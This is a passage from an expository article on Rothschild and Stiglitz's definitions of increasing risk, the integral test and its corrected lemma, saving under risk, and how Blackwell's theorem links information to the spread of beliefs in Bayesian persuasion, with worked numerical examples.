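# Rothschild-Stiglitz Methods for Risk, Persuasion and Screening, and the Cost of Information

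## Background: risk, beliefs and signals

In the 1970s the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz published two papers on uncertainty that researchers still build on. The earlier one, *Increasing Risk* (1970), compares four plausible definitions of when an uncertain quantity Y is "more variable" than another, X: Y is X plus random noise, every risk-averse person prefers X to Y, Y has more of its probability in the tails, or Y has the larger variance. They showed that the first three definitions give the same ranking, while variance gives a different one.

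The later paper, Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), models an insurance market in which customers know their own chance of an accident and the companies do not. A company can still learn something about their risk by offering several contracts and seeing who picks which. Stiglitz shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics with George Akerlof and Michael Spence for work on markets where one side knows more than the other. The literature review in *Optimal Insurance Menu Design under the Expected-Value Premium Principle* (2026) still starts from the 1976 paper.

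These results are separate. The 1976 paper does not cite the 1970 one, and although its customers dislike risk, its argument does not use the 1970 ranking. Later economists connected the two lines of work through the study of what people come to believe when they receive information. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*, combined the 1970 way of representing a distribution with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell to describe the beliefs that a piece of information can produce. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2026), in *Information Design and Mechanism Design*, treated the choices of what buyers learn and what a seller offers them as versions of one mathematical problem. Their seller is a monopolist with goods of varying quality, whereas the 1976 paper studies competing insurers, so the two papers share a type of problem but not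 a model.

### A distribution and a risk-averse buyer

Suppose a good has quality 0, 1, 2 or 3, each with probability one quarter. The mean quality is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5. A buyer knows these probabilities but cannot see the quality of the item in front of her.

The cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives, for each number, the probability that the outcome is that number or less. Here it is 0 below quality 0, 1/4 from 0 up to 1, 1/2 from 1 up to 2, 3/4 from 2 up to 3, and 1 from 3 onwards. Its graph is a staircase with four steps of equal height, and the height of each step is the probability of the outcome at which it occurs. The CDF therefore contains the same information as the list of probabilities, but it also works when quality can take any value in a range, and we can compare two CDFs point by point on one graph.

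The buyer's attitude to the gamble depends on her utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. In expected utility theory, she ranks uncertain prospects by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. She is risk-averse if the function is concave, meaning that each extra unit of quality adds less utility than the one before. If her utility is the square root of quality, for example, the four qualities give her utilities of 0, 1, 1.41 and 1.73, which average 1.04. She would prefer a guaranteed quality of 1.5, the gamble's mean, because it gives her a utility of 1.22. She would be equally happy with the gamble or a guaranteed quality of about 1.07, so she would give up about 0.43 units of average quality to avoid the risk.

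A buyer whose utility function is a straight line would give up nothing to avoid risk, and economists call her risk-neutral. The 1976 model assumes that customers are risk-averse and companies are risk-neutral. The usual justification is that a company with many independent policies can count on its average payout, while a customer has only one house or one car.

The figure of 0.43 comes from square-root utility, and a different concave function would produce a different figure. The 1970 paper therefore requires its ranking to hold for every risk-averse person, since a ranking that held only for square-root utility would be of little use to someone who does not know the buyers' utility function.

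### Signals and posteriors

In information economics, the unknown quality is the state, and the buyer's initial probabilities, one quarter for each quality, are her prior. A signal is a rule that sets the probability of each message in each state. The term refers to the whole rule, not to the single message the buyer sees. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, lists "information structure", "experiment" and "data-generating process" among other names for a signal.

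Suppose an inspector passes or fails each item. He always fails quality 0, always passes qualities 2 and 3, and passes quality 1 half the time. An item then passes with probability (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/8 and fails with probability 3/8. After the verdict the buyer revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule:

Pr(state given message) = Pr(message given state) × Pr(state) / Pr(message)

After a pass, the probability of quality 1 is (1/2 × 1/4)/(5/8) = 1/5. The revised probabilities are her posterior, and the expected quality under them is the posterior mean.

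| Quality | Prior | Chance of a pass | Posterior after a pass | Posterior after a fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 2/5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Mean quality | 1.5 | | 2.2 | 0.33 |

The prior matters as much as the signal, and people tend to forget the prior. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the example of a condition that affects 1 percent of people and a test that is positive for 95 percent of those who have it and 5 percent of those who do not. A positive result is 19 times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one. But healthy people outnumber sick people by 99 to 1, so the odds that someone who tests positive is sick are 19 to 99, or a probability of about 16 percent.

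Posteriors must average to the prior. In the example the buyer's posterior mean is 2.2 with probability 5/8 and 1/3 with probability 3/8, and 5/8 × 2.2 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 1.375 + 0.125 = 1.5, the prior mean. The same holds for each quality separately. Quality 1 has posterior probability 1/5 after a pass and 1/3 after a fail, and 5/8 × 1/5 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, its prior probability.

This holds whatever the numbers are. The probability of a message times the posterior probability of a state after that message is the probability that the state and the message occur together. Summing over all messages gives the probability of the state, which is the prior. Liang's intuition is that a person who expects new information to raise her estimate should have raised it already.

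The rule assumes that the buyer knows how the signal works. Suppose she wrongly thinks the inspector fails every item of quality 1. After a pass she expects quality 2.5, and after a fail 0.5. Items still pass five times in eight, so her estimates average 5/8 × 2.5 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 1.75, and she overrates the goods on average. Model builders can use the rule as a quick check. If the posteriors do not average to the prior, either the arithmetic is wrong or someone in the model misunderstands the signal.

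Before the inspection, the buyer's posterior mean is a random variable with its own CDF. If the inspector says nothing, it is always 1.5. If he reports the exact quality, it is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, which is the prior distribution. The pass-or-fail inspector falls in between. Quality has a variance of 1.25, and the posterior means under his signal have a variance of 0.82. The remaining 0.43 is the average variance within the buyer's posteriors, which measures her remaining uncertainty. Better information spreads her posterior means further apart, so a method for comparing risks can also be used to compare signals.

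The posterior mean can leave out information that matters, though. A belief split evenly between qualities 1 and 2 has a mean of 1.5, and so does a belief split evenly between 0 and 3. A risk-neutral buyer values the two equally, but the square-root buyer gets an expected utility of 1.21 from the first and 0.87 from the second. Tracking only the mean is therefore enough when payoffs are linear in the state. It is also enough in an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), *Bayesian Persuasion*, where the person acting loses the square of the gap between her action and the state, and the person informing her cares only about the action. Most of the progress since then has been on the special case where only the mean matters, and according to *Persuasion and Matching*, economists understand the general case far less well.

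### Persuasion and screening

In persuasion, a sender commits to a signal to influence the action of a receiver who updates by Bayes' rule. In screening, an uninformed party offers a menu so that informed parties reveal their private information by what they choose.

A seller who hires the inspector and lets buyers see every verdict is practicing persuasion. If he doesn't know how much each buyer cares about quality, he can also screen them by pricing a plain version and a premium version so that those who care more choose the premium one. Kamenica distinguishes persuasion from mechanism design, the wider field that includes screening, by what the designer can change. In persuasion, the designer takes the game as given and chooses who learns what, while in mechanism design he takes the information as given and chooses the game.

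The definition of persuasion requires the sender to commit to a signal and not hide its result. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor designs an investigation to suit himself, choosing which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but he must by law report the full outcome to the judge. Kamenica applies the same idea to a school that awards grades. The school may know each pupil's ability perfectly, as long as employers know the grading policy and the school sticks to it. The model does not describe a sender who can quietly drop unfavourable results, and a sensible receiver would not take that sender's messages at face value.

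In screening, by contrast, the party who lacks the information designs the menu of contracts. Customers in the 1976 insurance model differ only in their chance of an accident. If every type of customer buys the same contract, it is called a pooling contract, and if different types buy different contracts, the contracts are called separating. A typical menu offers full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a low one, and customers who expect few accidents are more willing to accept partial cover.

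"Signalling" is different from a signal as defined above, which is a rule linking messages to states. In the sense for which Spence won his share of the prize, signalling means that the informed party takes a costly and visible step to prove something, as when an able worker gets a degree mainly to show that she is able. The older literature can also be confusing, because Stiglitz himself used "screening" in 1975 for what economists now call signalling, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes in *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), its background paper for the prize.

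### Three things called a cost of information

Economists speak of the cost of information in three senses, and a model can contain one of them without the others.

The most literal cost of information is the resources that somebody spends on learning. In *Costly Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) have in mind the money spent on an experiment such as a drug trial, and they connect this with research on limited attention, where the scarce resource is a person's capacity to process information. In *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025), the players spend time and effort gathering information, and a more informative signal costs them more. A model in which the seller pays the inspector differs from one in which the buyer spends an evening reading his report, even if the report is the same. In either case the cost belongs to the signal as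 a whole, because the person bearing it must decide to do so before knowing whether the verdict will be a pass or a fail.

A customer can also let an insurer tell her apart from others by bearing risk, which leaves her worse off. Suppose she has 100 left after her premium, her policy leaves 36 of any loss uncovered, and she has an accident with probability one in ten. Her income averages 96.4. With square-root utility, her expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, the same as from a certain income of 96.04. The gap in her cover is therefore equivalent to losing 0.36, which nobody else receives. Nobody spends anything on research either, since she already knew her accident risk and the insurer learned about it from her choice. Rothschild and Stiglitz call such losses the "costs of separating" and trace them to incomplete insurance. The size of the loss depends on her attitude to risk,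 and it would be zero if she were risk-neutral.

The third sense is the zero cost that many models assume. Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 model makes this assumption, and they observe in their 2013 paper that applications ranging from internet advertising and bank regulation to medical testing and entertainment do too. Under this assumption, a sender withholds information only when revealing it would hurt him, never because it would be too expensive to obtain.

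Kamenica offers a partial defence. He answers the objection that no prosecutor can discover the whole truth by redefining the state as the result of the most informative investigation available. In the running example, if the best possible test can only separate qualities 0 and 1 from qualities 2 and 3, the modeller can treat the state as an expected quality of 0.5 or 2.5, each with probability one half, and carry on as before. This handles a limit on what anyone can learn, but if a finer test exists and costs more, redefining the state does not account for the extra cost. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (Augias and Uhe, 2025) also leaves out costs. It places bounds on how informative the sender's signal may be, which rules out some signals but assigns no cost to the rest.

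## Testing whether one distribution is riskier than another

Rothschild and Stiglitz compared four definitions of "riskier" based on everyday intuition, and each needs an exact form before anyone can check it on numbers. Let X, with CDF F, be the candidate for the safer quantity, and let Y, with CDF G, be the candidate for the riskier one. X and Y have the same mean and lie in a bounded range.

### Four definitions and one theorem

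Under the noise definition, Y is riskier than X if Y has the same distribution as X + Z, where the noise Z averages zero for each value that X can take. Replacing some of a lottery's prizes with further lotteries, each with an expected value equal to the prize it replaces, makes it riskier in this sense. Only the distributions have to match, so X and Y can come from unrelated draws.

The condition on Z is stricter than a lack of correlation, a point that Rothschild and Stiglitz credit to the econometrician Arthur Goldberger. Suppose X pays 1, 2 or 3 with equal odds, and Z subtracts 0.3 from the prizes of 1 and 3 and adds 0.6 to the prize of 2. Z averages zero, is uncorrelated with X and raises the variance of the prize from 0.67 to 0.85. But the prizes are now 0.7, 2.6 and 2.7, and a buyer who only wants to avoid falling short of 2.5 would prefer them, because her average shortfall drops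 from 0.67 to 0.6.

The definition based on risk aversion requires that E[U(X)] ≥ E[U(Y)] for every concave utility function U. The functions U(x) = x and U(x) = −x are both concave, so the two means must be equal.

Y has more weight in the tails than X if Y comes from X by mean-preserving spreads. Rothschild and Stiglitz define a single spread on four outcomes, a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < a₄. Some probability moves from a₂ down to a₁, and some moves from a₃ up to a₄, in amounts that keep the mean the same. For example, suppose a lottery pays 1 or 2 with equal odds. Moving probability 1/4 from 1 to 0 and 1/4 from 2 to 3 gives the prior in the running example, where qualities 0, 1, 2 and 3 each have probability 1/4. The general definition has to allow a sequence of spreads, because if Y is riskier than X and W is riskier than Y, then W should be riskier than X.

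The main theorem of the 1970 paper is that these three definitions always agree, while the fourth, larger variance, can rank a pair differently. Mathematicians already knew much of this, as Rothschild and Stiglitz acknowledged in a 1972 addendum. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992), in *Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread*, trace the parts to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya's book on inequalities and to a statistics text by Blackwell and Girshick. Several other economists were working on the question around 1970. Rothschild and Stiglitz added a self-contained proof that economists could read and a practical test.

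### The integral test

Write T(y) for the running integral of G minus the running integral of F:

T(y) = ∫ [G(x) − F(x)] dx, from the bottom of the range up to y

Y is riskier than X if and only if

T(y) ≥ 0 for every y, and T = 0 at the top of the range.

The condition at the top requires the means to be equal. The inequality compares average shortfalls, because the integral of a CDF up to y equals the average shortfall below y, which is the expected value of max(y − X, 0). Under the running prior, for example, the average shortfall below 2 is (2 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.75. The CDF is 1/4 between 0 and 1 and 1/2 between 1 and 2, and the area under it up to 2 is also 0.75. So Y is riskier than X if the two have the same mean and Y falls short of every target y by at least as much on average as X does.

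When G is riskier than F, the two CDFs may cross more than once. After a single spread, G lies above F up to some point and below it from there on. People sometimes use this single crossing as the test, but it is sufficient, not necessary. Suppose a lottery pays 1 or 4 with equal odds, and a fair coin toss then adds or subtracts 1 from the prize. The new lottery pays 0, 2, 3 or 5 with equal odds and is riskier, yet the CDFs cross three times.

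### Why the definitions agree

The proof establishes that the three conditions are equivalent by showing that the noise condition implies the risk-aversion condition, which implies the integral test, which in turn implies the noise condition.

Suppose Y = X + Z, where the noise Z has mean zero given any value of X. If U is concave, Jensen's inequality gives E[U(x + Z) | X = x] ≤ U(x) for each x. Averaging over X gives E[U(Y)] ≤ E[U(X)].

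Now suppose every risk-averse person prefers X to Y. Then the means are equal, so T = 0 at the top. To show that T(y) ≥ 0 at a particular y, we can use a person with utility −max(y − x, 0), who cares only about shortfalls below y. Her utility is concave because it rises in a straight line up to y and is flat afterwards. She therefore prefers X, so her average shortfall under Y is at least as large as under X, and the difference is T(y). Repeating this for every y gives the whole test, so these kinked functions are the only ones we have to check.

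Getting from the integrals back to noise takes more work, because somebody has to construct the noise. Rothschild and Stiglitz begin with distributions on finitely many outcomes, where G − F is a staircase. Since T can't be negative, the first step of the staircase that differs from zero must be positive. They pair it with the first negative step, trim the larger of the two until the areas match, and treat the result as one spread. Subtracting that spread removes at least one of the steps, and what remains still passes the test. The staircase has finitely many steps, so the process ends. (This part of the proof contains an error, discussed below.)

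Each spread corresponds to a noise variable. In the example, an item of quality 1 stays at 1 with probability 1/2, drops to 0 with probability 1/3 and rises to 3 with probability 1/6, so its average quality is still 1. An item of quality 2 stays at 2 with probability 1/2, drops to 0 with probability 1/6 and rises to 3 with probability 1/3. If the starting quality is equally likely to be 1 or 2, each of the four final qualities has probability 1/4. The noise lowers the square-root buyer's expected utility from 1 to 0.79 for an item of quality 1, and from 1.41 to 1.28 for an item of quality 2. The average of 0.79 and 1.28 is 1.04, her expected utility from the prior.

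For a sequence of spreads, we add the noise for each spread in turn. Each step is a table of transition probabilities under which the average result from any outcome equals that outcome, and multiplying two such tables gives another. For continuous distributions, Rothschild and Stiglitz approximate F and G by finer and finer step functions that pass the test, and construct the noise for each pair. Because the range is bounded, some subsequence of the joint distributions of outcome and noise converges, and in the limit the noise still averages zero at each outcome.

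The theorem can also be used in reverse to describe risk aversion, because a person's utility function is concave exactly when they dislike every mean-preserving spread. *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023) bases an experiment on this fact, so the researcher does not have to assume a formula for the subject's utility function. It argues that the Holt–Laury task, a standard list of choices between pairs of lotteries, is unfit to test for risk aversion, and that many of the task's "risk averse" results come from wrong assumptions about that formula.

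All this assumes expected utility. Without it, disliking every mean-preserving spread is a stronger property than preferring a certain payment to a lottery with the same mean. *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2023) connects the weaker property with a propensity to take full insurance, and the stronger one with a propensity to take both full and partial insurance.

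### Working the test by hand

With finitely many outcomes there is no need to check every y. The running integral of a staircase CDF consists of straight segments, with kinks only at outcomes that have positive probability. Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, states the resulting shortcut, which is to compare the running integrals at every outcome that either distribution can produce. The procedure is:

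- Check that the means are equal.
- List the outcomes of both distributions together, in increasing order.
- Start each running integral at 0 and, for each gap between neighbouring outcomes, add the gap times the CDF at its lower end.
- Subtract the safer candidate's running integral from the riskier candidate's at each outcome. The differences must never be negative, and the last one must be 0.

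The table below shows whether the running prior is riskier than two other lotteries, each with a mean of 1.5. Lottery A pays 1 or 2 with equal probability. Lottery B pays 0 with probability 0.3 and 15/7 (about 2.14) with probability 0.7.

| Outcome | Running integral, prior | Running integral, A | Prior minus A | Running integral, B | Prior minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
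| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 15/7 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |

The prior is riskier than A. For that comparison we only need the outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3, where the differences are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.

The prior is not riskier than B, because the difference is negative between 0 and 1.25. It turns negative just above 0 because B has probability 0.3 at the worst outcome and the prior has only 0.25. It reaches −0.05 at 1, returns to zero at 1.25 and is positive from there until the highest outcome. B is not riskier than the prior either, since the difference would then have to be zero or negative everywhere. Checking only at B's outcomes, 0 and 15/7, would show no negative number and lead to the wrong conclusion that the prior is riskier.

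### Why variance misleads

B has a lower variance than the prior (0.96 against 1.25), so a person who ranks by variance would call B safer. The square-root buyer would still choose the prior, which gives her an expected utility of 1.037 compared with 1.025 from B, because she particularly dislikes quality 0 and B produces it more often.

We can see where the two rankings part by writing both in terms of T. Integrating by parts twice, as HET Website's *Riskiness*, an online teaching page, does in its textbook version of the proof, gives for any smooth utility function

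E[U(X)] − E[U(Y)] = ∫ −U″(y) T(y) dy

The second derivative U″ is negative or zero for a risk-averse person, so −U″(y) is a weight that says how much she minds a shortfall around y. If T is never negative, the answer is positive whatever the weights are, and everybody agrees. For variance, the corresponding formula is

Var(Y) − Var(X) = 2 ∫ T(y) dy

which puts the same weight on every y. In the comparison of the prior with B, the area where T is negative is 0.03 and the area where it is positive is 0.17. The difference is 0.14, and twice that is the gap of 0.29 between the variances. The square-root buyer's weight is eight times as large at 0.5 as at 2, so for her the small negative area near the bottom outweighs the larger positive one.

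Constant weights correspond to a quadratic utility function. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that a person with any other concave utility function will disagree with the variance ranking on some pair of lotteries with equal means. A riskier distribution in the sense of the theorem always has a larger variance, so a smaller variance rules out that Y is riskier than X, but a larger variance does not prove that it is.

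James Tobin had suggested that mean and variance might suffice for a restricted class of distributions. Rothschild and Stiglitz agree when the distributions differ only by a shift and a uniform stretch, as normal distributions do. But they show that it is not enough for two numbers to describe each distribution. Their counterexample is a two-parameter family whose densities are made of two flat blocks. Within this family, the variance can rise at a fixed mean while some risk-averse people become better off.

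The ranking in the theorem is partial, so some pairs with the same mean have no ranking. Whenever T changes sign, one risk-averse person prefers X and another prefers Y. For the prior and B, a buyer who cares only about shortfalls below 1 prefers the prior (0.25 against 0.30), and a buyer who cares only about shortfalls below 2 prefers B (0.60 against 0.75). Variance ranks every pair with equal means, but for a pair like this one its ranking agrees with only one of the two buyers. A modeller who gets no ranking has to specify more about the buyer's utility. Rothschild and Stiglitz also mention a stricter ranking, under which X is safer than Y only if X is a mixture of Y and a certain payment of the mean, but they dismissed it because it ranks so few pairs.

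### The error in Lemma 1

Lemma 1 in the 1970 paper, which goes from the integral conditions to spreads, is false as stated. Its proof assumes that the first positive step of G − F ends strictly before the first negative step begins, but the two can touch. When they do, probability moves from one outcome to both sides of it, which the four-point definition of a spread does not cover.

The simplest counterexample compares a certain payment of 1 with a coin toss for 0 or 2. The coin toss is riskier by the integral test, and every risk-averse person prefers the certain payment. But a four-point spread has to take probability from two different outcomes, and a certain payment has only one, so no sequence of four-point spreads can turn the certain payment into the coin toss.

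Rasmusen and Petrakis found the faulty inequality and proposed a three-point spread, which moves probability from one outcome to one lower and one higher outcome. This definition also makes the noise easier to see. They credit David Hirshleifer with observing that a three-point spread amounts to waiting for the original lottery's result and then playing a fair gamble if it is the middle outcome.

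They also claimed that three-point and four-point spreads are equivalent, because two three-point spreads can make any four-point spread and vice versa. This is correct if spreads are treated only as changes in probability that can be added together. But they noted that moving from one distribution to another by four-point spreads can require negative probabilities along the way, so some intermediate steps may not be valid distributions.

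Rasmusen (2019), in *The Story of "Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread"*, recalls that Rothschild wrote back conceding "a glitch in our proof" and that Stiglitz did not reply. The *Journal of Economic Theory*, which had published the original paper, rejected the note. The same journal published a correction by Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997), *A Comment on Rothschild and Stiglitz's "Increasing Risk"*. According to Rasmusen, they raised a different objection, that the functions constructed in the proof may not be CDFs. They modified the spread and reported that all the 1970 conclusions still held. When Rasmusen raised his point again in 2000, the editor told him that it was correct but did not merit publication.

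Abe reports that Rajat Deb and Tae Kun Seo showed in 2011 that Lemma 1 holds for three-point spreads but, contrary to both corrections, not for four-point ones. The theorem still holds, because its proof works with three-point spreads in place of the original ones. This doesn't affect modellers who use the integral test, but any algorithm or proof that builds spreads should use three-point ones.

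Abe gives a direct method for building them. It starts from the safer distribution and finds the lowest outcome i that has less probability than in the riskier distribution, the lowest outcome j that has more, and the next outcome k above j that has less. It then moves probability out of j, sending a share (k − j)/(k − i) to i and the rest to k, until one of the three reaches its probability in the riskier distribution. The method then repeats these steps.

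This process takes two rounds to turn lottery A into the running prior. Outcome 1 has 1/4 too much probability, so the first round moves 1/6 to outcome 0 and 1/12 to outcome 3. Outcome 2 also has 1/4 too much, so the second round moves 1/12 to outcome 0 and 1/6 to outcome 3, which completes the prior. Abe proves that what remains after each round still passes the integral test, and that the process ends after finitely many rounds.

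Abe's method uses only outcomes that appear in at least one of the two distributions. An older method, from Machina and Pratt's *Increasing Risk: Some Direct Constructions* (1997), is more general because it also covers continuous distributions. It replaces part of the running integral with a straight line, which moves all the probability in an interval to the interval's ends. In Abe's example, the older method takes two rounds and his takes four, but the older method's intermediate step includes an outcome of 0.7, which neither lottery can pay. This matters in a model with a fixed list of quality grades.

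### How a riskier world changes the best choice

We can't infer how a risk-averse person will respond to a spread just from knowing that she dislikes it. Rothschild and Stiglitz covered both the definition of increasing risk and its consequences in one 1969 discussion paper, then published the consequences separately as *Increasing Risk II* (1971).

Suppose a person chooses δ to maximise E[V(θ, δ)], where θ is uncertain. At the best choice, the expected marginal payoff E[∂V/∂δ] is zero. *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (Kimball, 1989) states the 1971 rule that a riskier θ raises the best δ if ∂V/∂δ is convex in θ and lowers it if ∂V/∂δ is concave in θ.

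By the theorem, a spread raises the expected value of any convex function. If ∂V/∂δ is convex in θ, the expected marginal payoff at the old choice therefore rises above zero, and the person gains by choosing a larger δ. The argument requires the payoff to be concave in δ, so that a positive expected marginal payoff means the best δ is larger. If ∂V/∂δ is neither convex nor concave in θ, whether the person chooses a larger or smaller δ depends on the particular spread.

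The standard example is saving when future income is uncertain. A person earns 7 today and expects to earn 7 later. The interest rate is zero, and her utility in each period is the logarithm of her consumption, c. If the later income is certain, she saves nothing. Suppose instead that it will be 3 or 11 with equal odds. The marginal payoff of saving is the expected marginal utility of later consumption minus the marginal utility of consumption today. Marginal utility is 1/c, which is convex, so by the rule she saves more. If she still saved nothing, her expected marginal utility would be (1/3 + 1/11)/2 = 0.21 later, compared with 1/7 = 0.14 today. She saves 1, which makes the two equal, since (1/4 + 1/12)/2 = 1/6.

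Her risk aversion alone did not produce this result. A person with quadratic utility is also risk-averse, but her marginal utility is linear, so she would still save nothing. *Economic Consequences of Nth-Degree Risk Increases and Nth-Degree Risk Attitudes* (Jouini, Napp and Nocetti, 2013) shows that in this two-period model with separate utility for each period, every increase in income risk raises saving if and only if the marginal utility of later consumption is convex.

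Kimball measures the strength of the effect by prudence, −v‴/v″, where v is the utility of later consumption. Half the variance times prudence is approximately the certain loss of later income that would change saving as much as the risk does. In the example, average later consumption is 8, so prudence is 2/8. Half the variance is 8, so the loss is 2. The approximation happens to be exact here, since a person who earns 7 today and a certain 5 later would also save 1. The risk lowers her welfare by less than a certain loss of 2 would, since she would give up only about 1.07 of later consumption to be rid of it.

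The result changes if the risk is in the return on saving. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions* (Sandmo, 1970) contrasts two older remarks. Kenneth Boulding expected a man with an uncertain job to save more than a man with a safe one, while Alfred Marshall wrote that peasants had saved little when stronger men could take their stores. The risk is to income in Boulding's example and to the return on saving in Marshall's, where a peasant who saves more can lose more.

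If each unit saved becomes R units later, and the saver has no other later income, the marginal benefit of saving K is R × v′(KR). When marginal utility has a constant elasticity α, so that v′(c) = c^(−α), this benefit is proportional to R^(1−α). It is convex in R if α > 1, concave if α < 1, and constant if α = 1. The table shows the share of today's income saved when R is certain to be 1, and when R is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5.

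| Elasticity α | Share saved, certain return | Share saved, risky return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 (square-root utility) | 50% | 48.3% |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 53.6% |

All three savers are risk-averse, but they respond in three different ways. Sandmo attributes this to two opposing effects. A riskier return makes a person less willing to expose her money to loss, but it also makes her want to save more in case of a bad result. The first effect is larger if α is below 1, and the second is larger if α is above 1.

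The result in the last row depends on the saver having no other later income. With some other income, the marginal benefit for α = 2 is convex only where savings supply at least two-thirds of later consumption. More generally, Jouini and colleagues prove that no risk-averse person saves more at every level of other resources when the return becomes riskier. Similarly, a mean-preserving spread in the return on a risky asset does not always make a risk-averse investor hold less of it. By the rule, she will hold less if her marginal payoff from the asset is concave in its return, but risk aversion alone does not ensure this concavity.

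The distinction between income risk and return risk also matters for interpreting data. Self-employed people tend to save more than employees, and their incomes vary more. Sandmo warns against treating this as evidence of saving against income risk, because a self-employed person's future income often depends on what she puts into the business. The comparison therefore mixes income risk with return risk, and the theory does not predict whether return risk raises or lowers saving.

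## Finding which beliefs a signal can produce

A buyer's posterior means average to the prior mean, so we can apply the integral test to their distribution and the prior. This lets us find which distributions of posterior means a signal could give her. David Blackwell had found the link between information and spread in 1951, nineteen years before the Rothschild–Stiglitz paper, but he was comparing statistical experiments and had the integral test only for two states.

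### More information spreads beliefs out

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, started from a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Signal A is more informative than signal B if a person with A can do at least as well as a person with B in every decision problem. He compared this with a condition on the signals themselves, that someone could produce B by adding noise to A. Adding noise means replacing each message from A with a message from B, with probabilities that depend on A's message but not on the state.

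By Blackwell's theorem, these two rankings are the same. They also match a ranking by spread, which puts A above B if every convex function of the posterior belief has at least as high an average under A as under B. In 1951 Blackwell proved that adding noise never makes a signal more informative, but he proved the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein extended the converse to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* adds an equivalent criterion from DeGroot, which is that the better signal lowers expected uncertainty at least as much for every concave measure of uncertainty.

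Suppose a clerk copies the pass-or-fail inspector's verdicts into a catalogue but records a random third of the fails as passes. The buyer sees only the catalogue. A recorded pass has probability 5/8 + 1/8 = 3/4. Five-sixths of recorded passes are real passes, with a mean quality of 2.2, and one-sixth are altered fails, with a mean of 1/3. Her posterior mean after a recorded pass is therefore 5/6 × 2.2 + 1/6 × 1/3 = 1.89. After a recorded fail it is still 1/3.

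Adding noise to a signal averages posteriors in the same way. Each posterior under the noisy signal is an average of posteriors under the original signal, weighted by how likely each original message is given the noisy one. The original posterior therefore equals the noisy posterior plus a term that averages zero given the noisy posterior. This is the noise definition of increasing risk, applied to beliefs.

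Spreading out the buyer's beliefs is valuable when it helps her choose a better action. If the price is 2, a risk-neutral buyer who sees the original verdicts buys after a pass and gains 0.125 on average. With the catalogue she never buys, because her highest estimate of the value is 1.89. At a price of 1, she gains 0.75 on average with the verdicts and 0.67 with the catalogue. The expected payoff from each action is linear in her belief, and she takes the action with the highest payoff. Her payoff is therefore the maximum of several linear functions, which is convex, so spreading out her beliefs can raise her average payoff and cannot lower it.

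### Which posterior means are feasible

A signal can produce a given distribution of posterior means exactly when that distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the prior. Gentzkow and Kamenica used this result in 2016 to analyse persuasion. The prior is the riskier distribution here because it is the distribution of the buyer's posterior means when she learns everything.

The prior is riskier than any distribution of posterior means that a signal can produce. After any message, the true quality equals the posterior mean plus an error that averages zero, so the prior is the distribution of posterior means plus noise.

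For the other direction, suppose the proposed distribution is a contraction of the prior. By the 1970 theorem, we can add noise to each of its outcomes and get the prior back. Adding the noise to outcome 1, for example, gives a distribution over qualities 0 to 3 with mean 1, which we treat as the buyer's posterior. The posteriors for all the outcomes, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, add up to the prior, and a signal exists for any set of posteriors with this property.

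Sinander (2026), in *Not Strassen's theorem*, objects to crediting this result to a 1965 theorem by Volker Strassen. Strassen's theorem lets us choose both the signal and the state, as long as the state has the right distribution. In an economic model the state is already given. For example, the item a buyer is considering has some quality before anybody designs a test. Proving the result for a given state takes an extra step, but the set of feasible distributions is the same. Sinander finds versions of the correct result in Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya (1929), in Blackwell's 1951 paper and in a 2014 working paper by Anton Kolotilin.

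The extra step also assumes that the signal can use a source of randomness unrelated to the state, an assumption that Sinander says economists usually leave implicit. The assumption matters when there are only a few states. An inspector who can't randomise can only sort the four qualities into groups, which he can do in 15 ways. He could produce posterior means of 1 and 2 with equal odds, but he would need to randomise to produce 1.1 and 1.9 with equal odds.

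### The band between two curves

We can draw every feasible distribution of the posterior mean as a curve on one graph. For any signal, let c(x) be the integral of the CDF of the posterior mean up to x. The slope of c at x is the probability that the posterior mean is x or less, so c is convex. If the signal has finitely many messages, c has a kink at each posterior mean, and its slope rises there by the probability of that mean.

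With no information, the curve is flat up to 1.5 and then rises with slope 1. With full information, it is the running integral of the prior CDF. The table shows both curves, along with those for the pass-or-fail inspector and for a signal that gives posterior means of 1 and 2 with equal probability.

| x | No information | Means 1 and 2 | Pass or fail | Full information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
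| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
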